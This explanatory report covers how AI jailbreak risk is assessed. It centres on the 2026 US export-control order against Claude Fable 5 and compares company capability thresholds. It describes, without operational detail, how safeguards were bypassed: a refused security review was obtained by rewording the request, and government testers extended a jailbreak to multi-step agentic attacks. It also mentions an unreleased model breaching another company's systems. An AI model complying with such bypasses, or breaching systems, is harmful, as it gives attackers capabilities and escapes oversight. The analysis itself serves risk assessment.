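# How the misuse risk of jailbroken AI models is judged and weighed against the benefits of access

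## What a jailbreak is and why governments see it as a route to weapons

A jailbreak is a way of getting round an AI model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous collections of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long technical tasks. Developers use training and filters to make them refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Early chatbots were very easy to jailbreak, but this didn't matter much because they could give a serious attacker very little help. Jailbreaks matter more now, and in June 2026 the US government invoked export controls against two models from the developer Anthropic because of a reported jailbreak.

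After someone shows that a jailbreak works, the harder task is to judge how much it would help an attacker, given what the attacker could get elsewhere, and whether that help justifies taking a useful tool away from everyone else.

### Why the dangerous knowledge is in the model at all

A model that refuses a question about nerve agents usually still has the relevant chemical knowledge. In the first of two broad stages of training, the model learns from a vast range of text and gains general abilities, both useful and harmful. In the second, the developer adjusts how the model responds, including what it refuses, but most of what the model learned in the first stage remains. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that current safety training changes "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities".

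Developers try to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, but much of it is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Data about pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines, but it could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all such data would ruin the model for medicine and computer security. A model can also develop a dangerous ability by combining harmless sources, such as general chemistry and an unrelated optimisation method. Researchers have tried removing specific knowledge after training, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a modest amount of further training may bring it back.

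The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that filtering training data shows promise and seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For now, though, developers of the most capable models mostly leave the knowledge in and use safeguards to restrict access to it.

### The layers of safeguard

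Developers start with refusal training. They show the model examples of requests it should decline, then reward the answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying a written set of principles. Too much refusal training makes a model decline ordinary medical questions.

Developers also use safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the main model's requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Some are language models with a short instruction to look for harmful content. Others are trained specifically for the job, and the kind that needs the least computing power uses the main model's internal calculations. Any classifier strict enough to catch nearly every harmful request will also block harmless ones, which are known as false positives.

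Anthropic deliberately accepts many false positives so that fewer harmful requests get through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin of probably harmless requests that the classifier also blocks. For Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June dispute, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The model's biology safeguards use the same design, according to a later Anthropic post. The classifier blocks clearly harmful and dual-use content plus a margin of very likely benign content, and sends the blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic has since redrawn that boundary to let more harmless biology requests through.

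Account controls determine who gets which version of a model. A developer can check identities, limit what new users can do, or offer trusted access, which gives only vetted users a more capable or less restricted model. Claude Mythos 5, the other model in the dispute, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

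Monitoring works more slowly. Developers log what users ask, look for patterns of misuse that don't show up in any single conversation, send doubtful cases to human reviewers and close accounts. In severe cases they contact the police. Keeping these logs reduces users' privacy.

No layer is reliable alone, so developers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth. A person who gets past the refusal training still faces the classifiers, and one who gets past both still has their activity logged. This describes closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so most of the outer layers no longer apply. As Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, "Once model weights are published, developers lose control."

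### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. This matters because most serious attacks take several steps, and someone with help on only one is still stuck on the rest. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which unblocks only material within the safety margin that is very unlikely to do harm.

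Universal jailbreaks are rarer, though how rare can change within months. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in January 2026 testers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on an Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a stronger method of attack. By April it had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results concern different companies' defences, so they aren't directly comparable, but they do show how quickly a claim of robustness can become outdated.

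### From jailbreak to weapon

David Sacks, who co-chairs the panel that advises the US president on science and technology, gave the government's view of the June case in a social media post. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a news agency report, Sacks could not fathom how Anthropic could call "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" anything but serious. That phrase packs a lot together. Laid out in full, the argument needs five premises:

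1. The model has a dangerous capability.
2. A safeguard is what withholds it.
3. The jailbreak removes that safeguard.
4. A hostile person obtains the jailbreak.
5. That person can turn the output into a working attack.

Evidence of a dangerous capability has to come from testing the model with its safeguards off, since a test with them on also measures the safeguards. This evidence is strong for cyberattacks. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The evidence is weaker for biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish that the models have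 this capability.

An attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak if a search engine or a weaker model gives the same answer freely. Anthropic replied in June that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. A classifier with a wide safety margin also blocks plenty of harmless material by design, so getting a blocked answer out of the model proves little until someone checks whether the answer is harmful.

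To show that a jailbreak removes the safeguard, someone other than its finder should reproduce it, test it on many different requests, and check whether it lasts through a long conversation or automated task. Screenshots are much weaker evidence. When a well-known hacker posted screenshots from Fable 5 covering topics from chemistry to explosives, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. That definition makes harm part of what counts as a jailbreak, which favors developers. It is clearer to call any bypass a jailbreak and then assess how much it matters.

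A jailbreak also has to reach a hostile person before it leads to harm. Officials worried that the models' cyber capabilities would be available "to people who shouldn't have them", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise describes a belief that the jailbreak could let non-approved users in, which is a claim about what might happen. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, found the June jailbreak, and if a finder keeps a method confidential until the developer blocks it, hostile people don't get to use it. An assessor needs to know how much skilled work the jailbreak took to find, because that indicates how soon someone hostile will find it too.

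The last premise concerns weaponisation, which means turning a model's output into a working attack. Models make mistakes, and if only an expert can tell which parts of the output work, the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. Anthropic rates a jailbreak as less serious for this reason in a second post, on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can't provide. Cyberattacks have fewer such obstacles, and Bengio and colleagues cite companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. This makes the premise believable for cyberattacks in general, but it doesn't show that a jailbreak gave the attackers something they lacked in any particular case.

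Because all five premises must hold, their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This is the sceptic's strongest calculation, but it covers only one attacker. Once a jailbreak is public, thousands of people can try it, and only one of them has to succeed. If the harm is large enough, an official can reasonably act on the risk even though the five premises probably won't all hold.

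### Why officials reach for weapons law

One reason officials describe jailbreaks as a problem of weapons and foreigners is that existing export law lets them act on those grounds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority for the June order. The act lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods and technology. Commerce can also tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used them this broadly before the June order. Just Security adds that without wider AI safety rules, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives.

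The frame also fits some features of the technology. A closed model is a single system that serves the whole world, so a flaw in it can be exploited everywhere at once, by users whose nationality the developer often can't check. Jailbreaks are also very easy to copy. Many are just text, so unlike a stolen missile part, they don't have to be physically carried across a border.

Those same features make export control a poor fit. A rule about foreign nationals doesn't stop a hostile citizen at home, and text can cross borders regardless of the licence terms. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was also hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

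The deeper problem with the weapons analogy is dual use. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the dilemma at the heart of AI security as the fact that the same tools can aid defenders and attackers. A company fixing its software and an attacker trying to break in must both first find the holes. Anthropic lists breaking into systems, and writing the code to do it, among the daily tasks of security professionals, who do this with the owner's permission to see whether an attacker could. An attacker's request may look identical to a professional's and differ only in who is asking and with what authority. A classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart, which is the main argument for account controls.

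### Why nobody expects a perfect safeguard

Developers say that some jailbreaks will always get through. Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and compares the situation to ordinary software, which always has some vulnerabilities. CNAS explains that a model learns the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples, so that line is only ever approximate. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), published in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, concludes that organisations should manage jailbreaks as they manage software flaws, by ranking and fixing them as they turn up.

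In May 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, supported this expectation with a mathematical proof in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. NIST's 9 June page on the proof quotes his summary, which is that no finite set of guardrails can be "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are safeguards, and adversarial prompts are written to defeat them.

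The theorem is narrower than that sentence. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with a policy and the set of all prompts that are unacceptable under it. The set is infinite, because anyone can make an unacceptable prompt longer. The paper then defines a checker, C(T, p), which returns 1 only when p is a valid proof of a true statement T. The theorem states that for any such checker there is a true statement T about these prompts that the checker cannot verify, meaning that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

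The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. For a given number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many prompts. If the checker could verify T for one of them, someone could write a program that searches through every prompt and every proof until it finds such a case, then prints the prompt. That program needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that only programs longer than n can output. This is a contradiction, so when n is large the checker cannot verify T for any prompt.

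Vassilev proves a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length, and notes that there are still far too many possible prompts to test them all.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the theorem alone doesn't establish that. Under the theorem, the checker can't verify a fact about how short a program could produce the prompt, which is separate from whether the prompt is dangerous. A system that refused every request would be consistent with the theorem, yet nobody could jailbreak it. The conclusion also requires that the system answer ordinary requests and tell them from dangerous ones in human language, which is ambiguous without limit. Vassilev argues for this at length. The argument is very plausible, and the record of broken safeguards supports it.

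Even on its strongest reading, the proof leaves open most of what an assessor needs to know. It doesn't show how to find a jailbreak, how long the search would take, or whether the resulting prompt would unblock something trivial or something very harmful. NIST uses the proof to argue for constant upkeep, with teams that look for new adversarial prompts before attackers do, regular updates to block what they find, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when a jailbreak succeeds anyway. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev points out that finding and using an unknown flaw in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state. The six hours that the UK institute needed in April suggest that a jailbreak still took far fewer resources, at least for a skilled team.

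## The 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep the model from all foreign nationals, and by that night nobody could use it. The law firm note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order followed a jailbreak report that very few outsiders have read, so most accounts of how dangerous the jailbreak was come from people with a stake in the answer.

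### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed the dispute for Fortune from interviews with people on various sides. In April Anthropic began sharing an earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected companies find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers do. The government later approved a list of 111 organisations for access. Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

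Anthropic told the government several times about the planned launch and heard no objection, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call about something else with White House officials when he mentioned the finding. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading lab's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

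The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, presidential adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". A source close to the company denied any such refusal, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

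The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June, Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter under which Commerce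 can reimpose the controls if the company falls short or circumstances change.

### The legal authority

Accounts of the order's legal basis conflict because Commerce sent the letter privately and the first analysts had to guess. Just Security correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act, but described a power over weapons of mass destruction rather than the one Commerce used. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

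Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in it:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

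Neither fits the order well. The second concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied to every foreign national. Commerce had also told industry, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the cloud is not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think the department lacks that power now.

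Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable 5's users only send prompts and receive answers, and never see the model's parameters or code. Commerce's best reply would be that users could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the regulations don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreign national as an export, even though a determined person can reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

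The two grounds concern how important a technology is and who might get hold of it, not how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. Officials could have issued the same letter after a trivial bypass or a disastrous one, so the letter is weak evidence of how serious this jailbreak was.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her the research paper and asked for her opinion. She has said Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes.

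In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source software with publicly documented flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave both to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied with a differently worded request of a kind that programmers make every day. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

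*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", short programs that show that a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 had produced such code for one flaw. Both this description and the description of the code as a test of a repair are probably accurate. The two kinds of script can be nearly the same program, since checking that a flaw is fixed means trying to exploit it.

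Officials described a much bigger problem than Moussouris did. Sacks wrote that the warning came from "a highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government (The Next Web, 2026). The administration told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Either the officials had other evidence, or they mistook a partial bypass for a complete one.

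Amazon had little commercial reason to exaggerate, because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud business. This makes it a credible source for the claim that the bypass worked, which nobody seriously disputes. But Amazon hasn't publicly endorsed the officials' description of the extent of the bypass.

Moussouris argues that the finding was "not a guardrail bypass" because the researchers asked for legitimate defensive work and got it. That description seems wrong, since Fable 5 refused the task in one form and did it in another, which is what bypassing a safeguard means. Her argument is much stronger as a reason to consider the bypass less serious.

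### The replication test

Anthropic first responded, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. It complained that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence". The same statement says Anthropic had reviewed a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order, although CNAS repeats the phrase "verbal evidence" in a way that suggests nobody had anything in writing.

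On 30 June Anthropic published a more systematic comparison, in which it gave other models the same problems to see whether Fable 5 had done anything they could not. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Every model tested also succeeded at the single exploit demonstration, including those three, GPT-5.4 and four other Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7).

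If this is right, the second premise of the weapons argument fails for everything in the Amazon report, because safeguards were not keeping these results from attackers, who could get them from a model that anyone could already use. Alex Stamos, a security expert who spoke with the technical staff involved, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic ran the test on its own behalf, weeks after losing its main product, and its post doesn't include the prompts, the number of attempts or the scoring rules. The test code also mixed documented flaws with planted ones. Documented flaws may have been described in a model's training data, which would make them fairly easy to find again. The planted flaws avoid that problem, but Anthropic doesn't report results for the two kinds separately.

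A bigger gap is that the comparison covers only what the researchers happened to get out of Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On this view, the worry was what else Fable 5 could do once someone had bypassed its safeguards. Testing that would mean trying the same technique on much harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe any such test.

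### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to target the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases (CyberScoop reported 99.9 per cent) and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

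Blocking the technique causes more false positives during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how large the increase is, so nobody outside the company can weigh it against the benefit. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would only weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about Anthropic's ability to block the technique, but the false positives are the kind of damage she predicted.

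The benefit of the fix looks small. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced both the flaws and the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's own test. An attacker who wanted those particular results could presumably still get them. The fix makes more sense as a way to keep people further from Fable 5's more dangerous abilities, or as a concession to end the order.

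Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave the company's public comment in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She writes that Amazon's testers helped improve the protections and that the updated model does not give adversaries "significant new security capabilities". She praises Anthropic's account of the episode but does not say how serious the original finding was.

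### What the British testers achieved

Better evidence for the government's worry was public before the order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released at launch on 9 June, includes a statement from the UK AI Security Institute about its attempts to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

Within a few hours, the institute had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it had extended the jailbreak to agentic work, in which the model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The jailbreak "sometimes enabled multiple steps" of malicious activity in this setting. The testers could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but they were working on changes that might allow it. They called the results interim and warned against comparing Fable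 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took.

CNAS and Anthropic each reported only part of the institute's findings. CNAS wrote that the institute extended its jailbreak to agentic workflows within days, but did not mention that the jailbreak worked only some of the time. Anthropic's statement of 12 June said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that the safeguards were substantially more effective than any before them. That is consistent with the institute's findings, but the statement omitted that government testers had got partway through malicious tasks. Anthropic's later view that all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were minor is harder to reconcile with those findings, unless it was counting only reports made after the launch.

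Other tests in the system card favour Anthropic. An automated attacker completed 5 per cent of a set of short cyber tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, though contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with protections similar to Fable 5's and couldn't use highly automated methods. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, got Opus 4.8 with those protections to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after spending five days adapting an earlier method.

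The capabilities that the safeguards blocked were also much greater than any shown in the Amazon report. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 per cent of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. An official could have made a reasonable case for caution from the system card alone.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The outputs that Amazon's researchers obtained probably gave attackers little or nothing new. Anthropic's test and Moussouris's reading both support this, though both reached the public through Anthropic. Stamos, by contrast, based his view on his own conversations with the staff involved. There is no public evidence of a universal jailbreak or of an attack that used the technique.

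It is much less clear how far a skilled and patient attacker could have taken the technique. The British results make it plausible that someone could have got more, but the institute used its own methods, and nobody has shown that Amazon's would have produced the same results. The public accounts don't name the five other companies or describe their findings. The officials' alarm would be easier to understand if each company had reproduced the bypass independently or found a different one, but if they were only passing on Amazon's news, their reports would add no evidence.

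Officials may also have had reasons largely unrelated to the jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported that concerns about unauthorised Chinese access contributed to the decision, and the dispute over the Glasswing list had already damaged trust.

The government's own assessment would help most. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre. Members of Congress had asked for the department's evaluation method in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

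CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic, which says the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the protections that its order treated as inadequate. Shortly before the dispute, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Without those evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI tested the bypass before 12 June or only afterwards.

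## Deciding which harmful capabilities matter most

The June order was about cyberattacks, and the public dispute hardly touched on Fable 5's biological dangers. On 7 August Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed the model could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon, meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. In 2025 several developers had said only that their tests couldn't rule out such help. Someone with time to investigate only one of two jailbreaks, one for hacking and one for virology, has to decide which matters more.

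### What makes one capability worse than another

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, sets five conditions for the capabilities it tracks most closely. There must be a plausible route from the model to harm, and a way to measure a model's progress along that route. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also be new, meaning that the same attacker couldn't have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

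Analysts rank the capabilities that meet those conditions by asking how bad the worst outcome could be, whether a lack of expertise is what holds attackers back, how many people would try to cause harm, whether anyone could undo it, and whether defenders gain as much as attackers.

A model mostly supplies know-how, so it helps most when people lack expertise and very little when they lack a material such as uranium. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, uses this idea to set a threshold for models that can substitute for the "scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons.

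The number of people who would try to misuse a model matters especially for jailbreaks. In a 2025 revision of the same policy, Anthropic said that its main weapons scenario involved many users getting an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model.

The extra expected harm from a model is roughly N × Δp × L, where N is the number of people or groups who would attempt an attack, Δp is how much the model raises each one's chance of success, and L is the harm a successful attack causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups would attempt a biological attack, the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a successful attack kills a million people. The model then adds 10,000 expected deaths. If 1,000 people would attempt a shooting or bombing, the model raises each one's chance by 1 percentage point,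 and a successful attack kills ten, it adds 100.

The biological figure is much larger but much less certain. If the true increase in each group's chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to ten and the ranking reverses. Nobody can measure such a small probability directly, so people who agree on all the facts about a model can still rank its dangers differently. The formula also leaves out defenders, who may use the same capability to prevent attacks.

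### Comparing the kinds of attack

At worst, biological weapons could do more harm than anything else a small group could plausibly make, because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after its release. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model can explain methods, plan work and help diagnose why an experiment failed, and Anthropic says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A model can't supply the pathogen, the laboratory or practical experience. That limit may weaken, since one of OpenAI's thresholds covers a model connected to equipment that completes the whole process without a person. Few people would try to make such a weapon, but some of them have a government's resources. In its 2026 threat assessment, cited by Anthropic, the US intelligence community judges that several states probably maintain offensive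 biological and chemical programmes. Defenders can use the same models to develop vaccines and treatments, but an outbreak would spread while these were being tested and manufactured.

The harm from a chemical weapon depends on how much an attacker can make and deliver, because chemicals don't reproduce as pathogens do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and its own production plant, and its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo underground killed 14 people. A model could replace some of the chemists' knowledge and help with troubleshooting, but it could not replace the plant, the controlled ingredients or the means of spreading the agent. OpenAI puts biological testing first because the potential harm is greater, and it also uses the results as an indicator for chemistry. This saves effort, but the biology tests could miss a model that is much better at chemistry than at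 biology.

Nuclear weapons could do enormous harm, but expertise is a much smaller part of the barrier to building one. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only states have built the industrial plants that make them. A model might speed up calculations for a state programme that already has the material. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, needs less skill and would probably kill far fewer people, though it could make part of a city unusable for years. The attacker would still have to obtain the radioactive material. OpenAI lists both kinds of weapon only as areas for research, and notes that work on them has to account for classified information. That secrecy makes it hard for a company to check how much accurate information a model can provide.

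A model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself. It can search code for flaws, write the program that exploits them and operate the tools, all without a laboratory or ingredients. It may still lack a way into a closed network, or knowledge of how a particular factory or power station runs. A very large number of people would try, since cybercrime is profitable. The usual harm is financial, and victims can often restore their systems from backups, though they can't make stolen data secret again. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that was among the costliest on record, did about $10 billion of damage, far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid for weeks could be much worse. Defenders also benefit greatly from access, because they can use the same model to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

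Attacks with explosives or firearms rank lowest on most of these tests. Instructions and examples have been public for decades, expertise is rarely the main obstacle, and the harm from one attack is limited. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, one of the deadliest in US history, killed 168 people. A model could help with planning and answer technical questions, but the attacker still has to get weapons or materials. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for such attacks. That is reasonable for documents about catastrophes, but the risk isn't negligible, because far more people attempt this kind of violence than attempt to make a pathogen.

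### Where companies set their thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. The table compares the framework's thresholds with those of the other two companies.

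| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Lower: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Upper: replaces the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. | No threshold in this policy. |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment. | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. |
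| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Critical and tracked levels, which also cover nuclear and radiological threats. | Critical level, with no tracked level. |

The wording of capability thresholds leaves plenty of room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that OpenAI's lower biological threshold doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among 10,000 novices, that is the difference between enabling one and enabling all 10,000. The post also objects that the lower cyber threshold requires automation, although a model could make human hackers far more effective before it could automate their work. This objection seems right, and it applies directly to jailbreaks because the typical user of a jailbroken model is a person who wants help.

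Anthropic's two thresholds also have different standards for resisting jailbreaks. At the lower one, a developer should show that its safeguards are difficult to bypass reliably and for long. At the upper one, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A method that takes a skilled team several hours to find may therefore be tolerable at the lower threshold while it stays secret, because novices probably couldn't find it. At the upper threshold, attackers could hire such a team. Anthropic recommends these standards for the whole industry. It expects to meet the lower one but doesn't guarantee it, and it won't commit to meeting all of them regardless of what competitors do.

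OpenAI's thresholds are the oldest of the three and may soon change. The company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 definitions two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had become the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, a threshold that the AI Lab Watch post had said sounded extremely high.

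Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened the safeguards, judged them sufficient and released the model on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. In effect, such a threshold requires the developer to improve its safeguards, and the developer decides when they are good enough. A jailbreak of a model above the threshold deserves more attention because the case for releasing the model depended on those safeguards.

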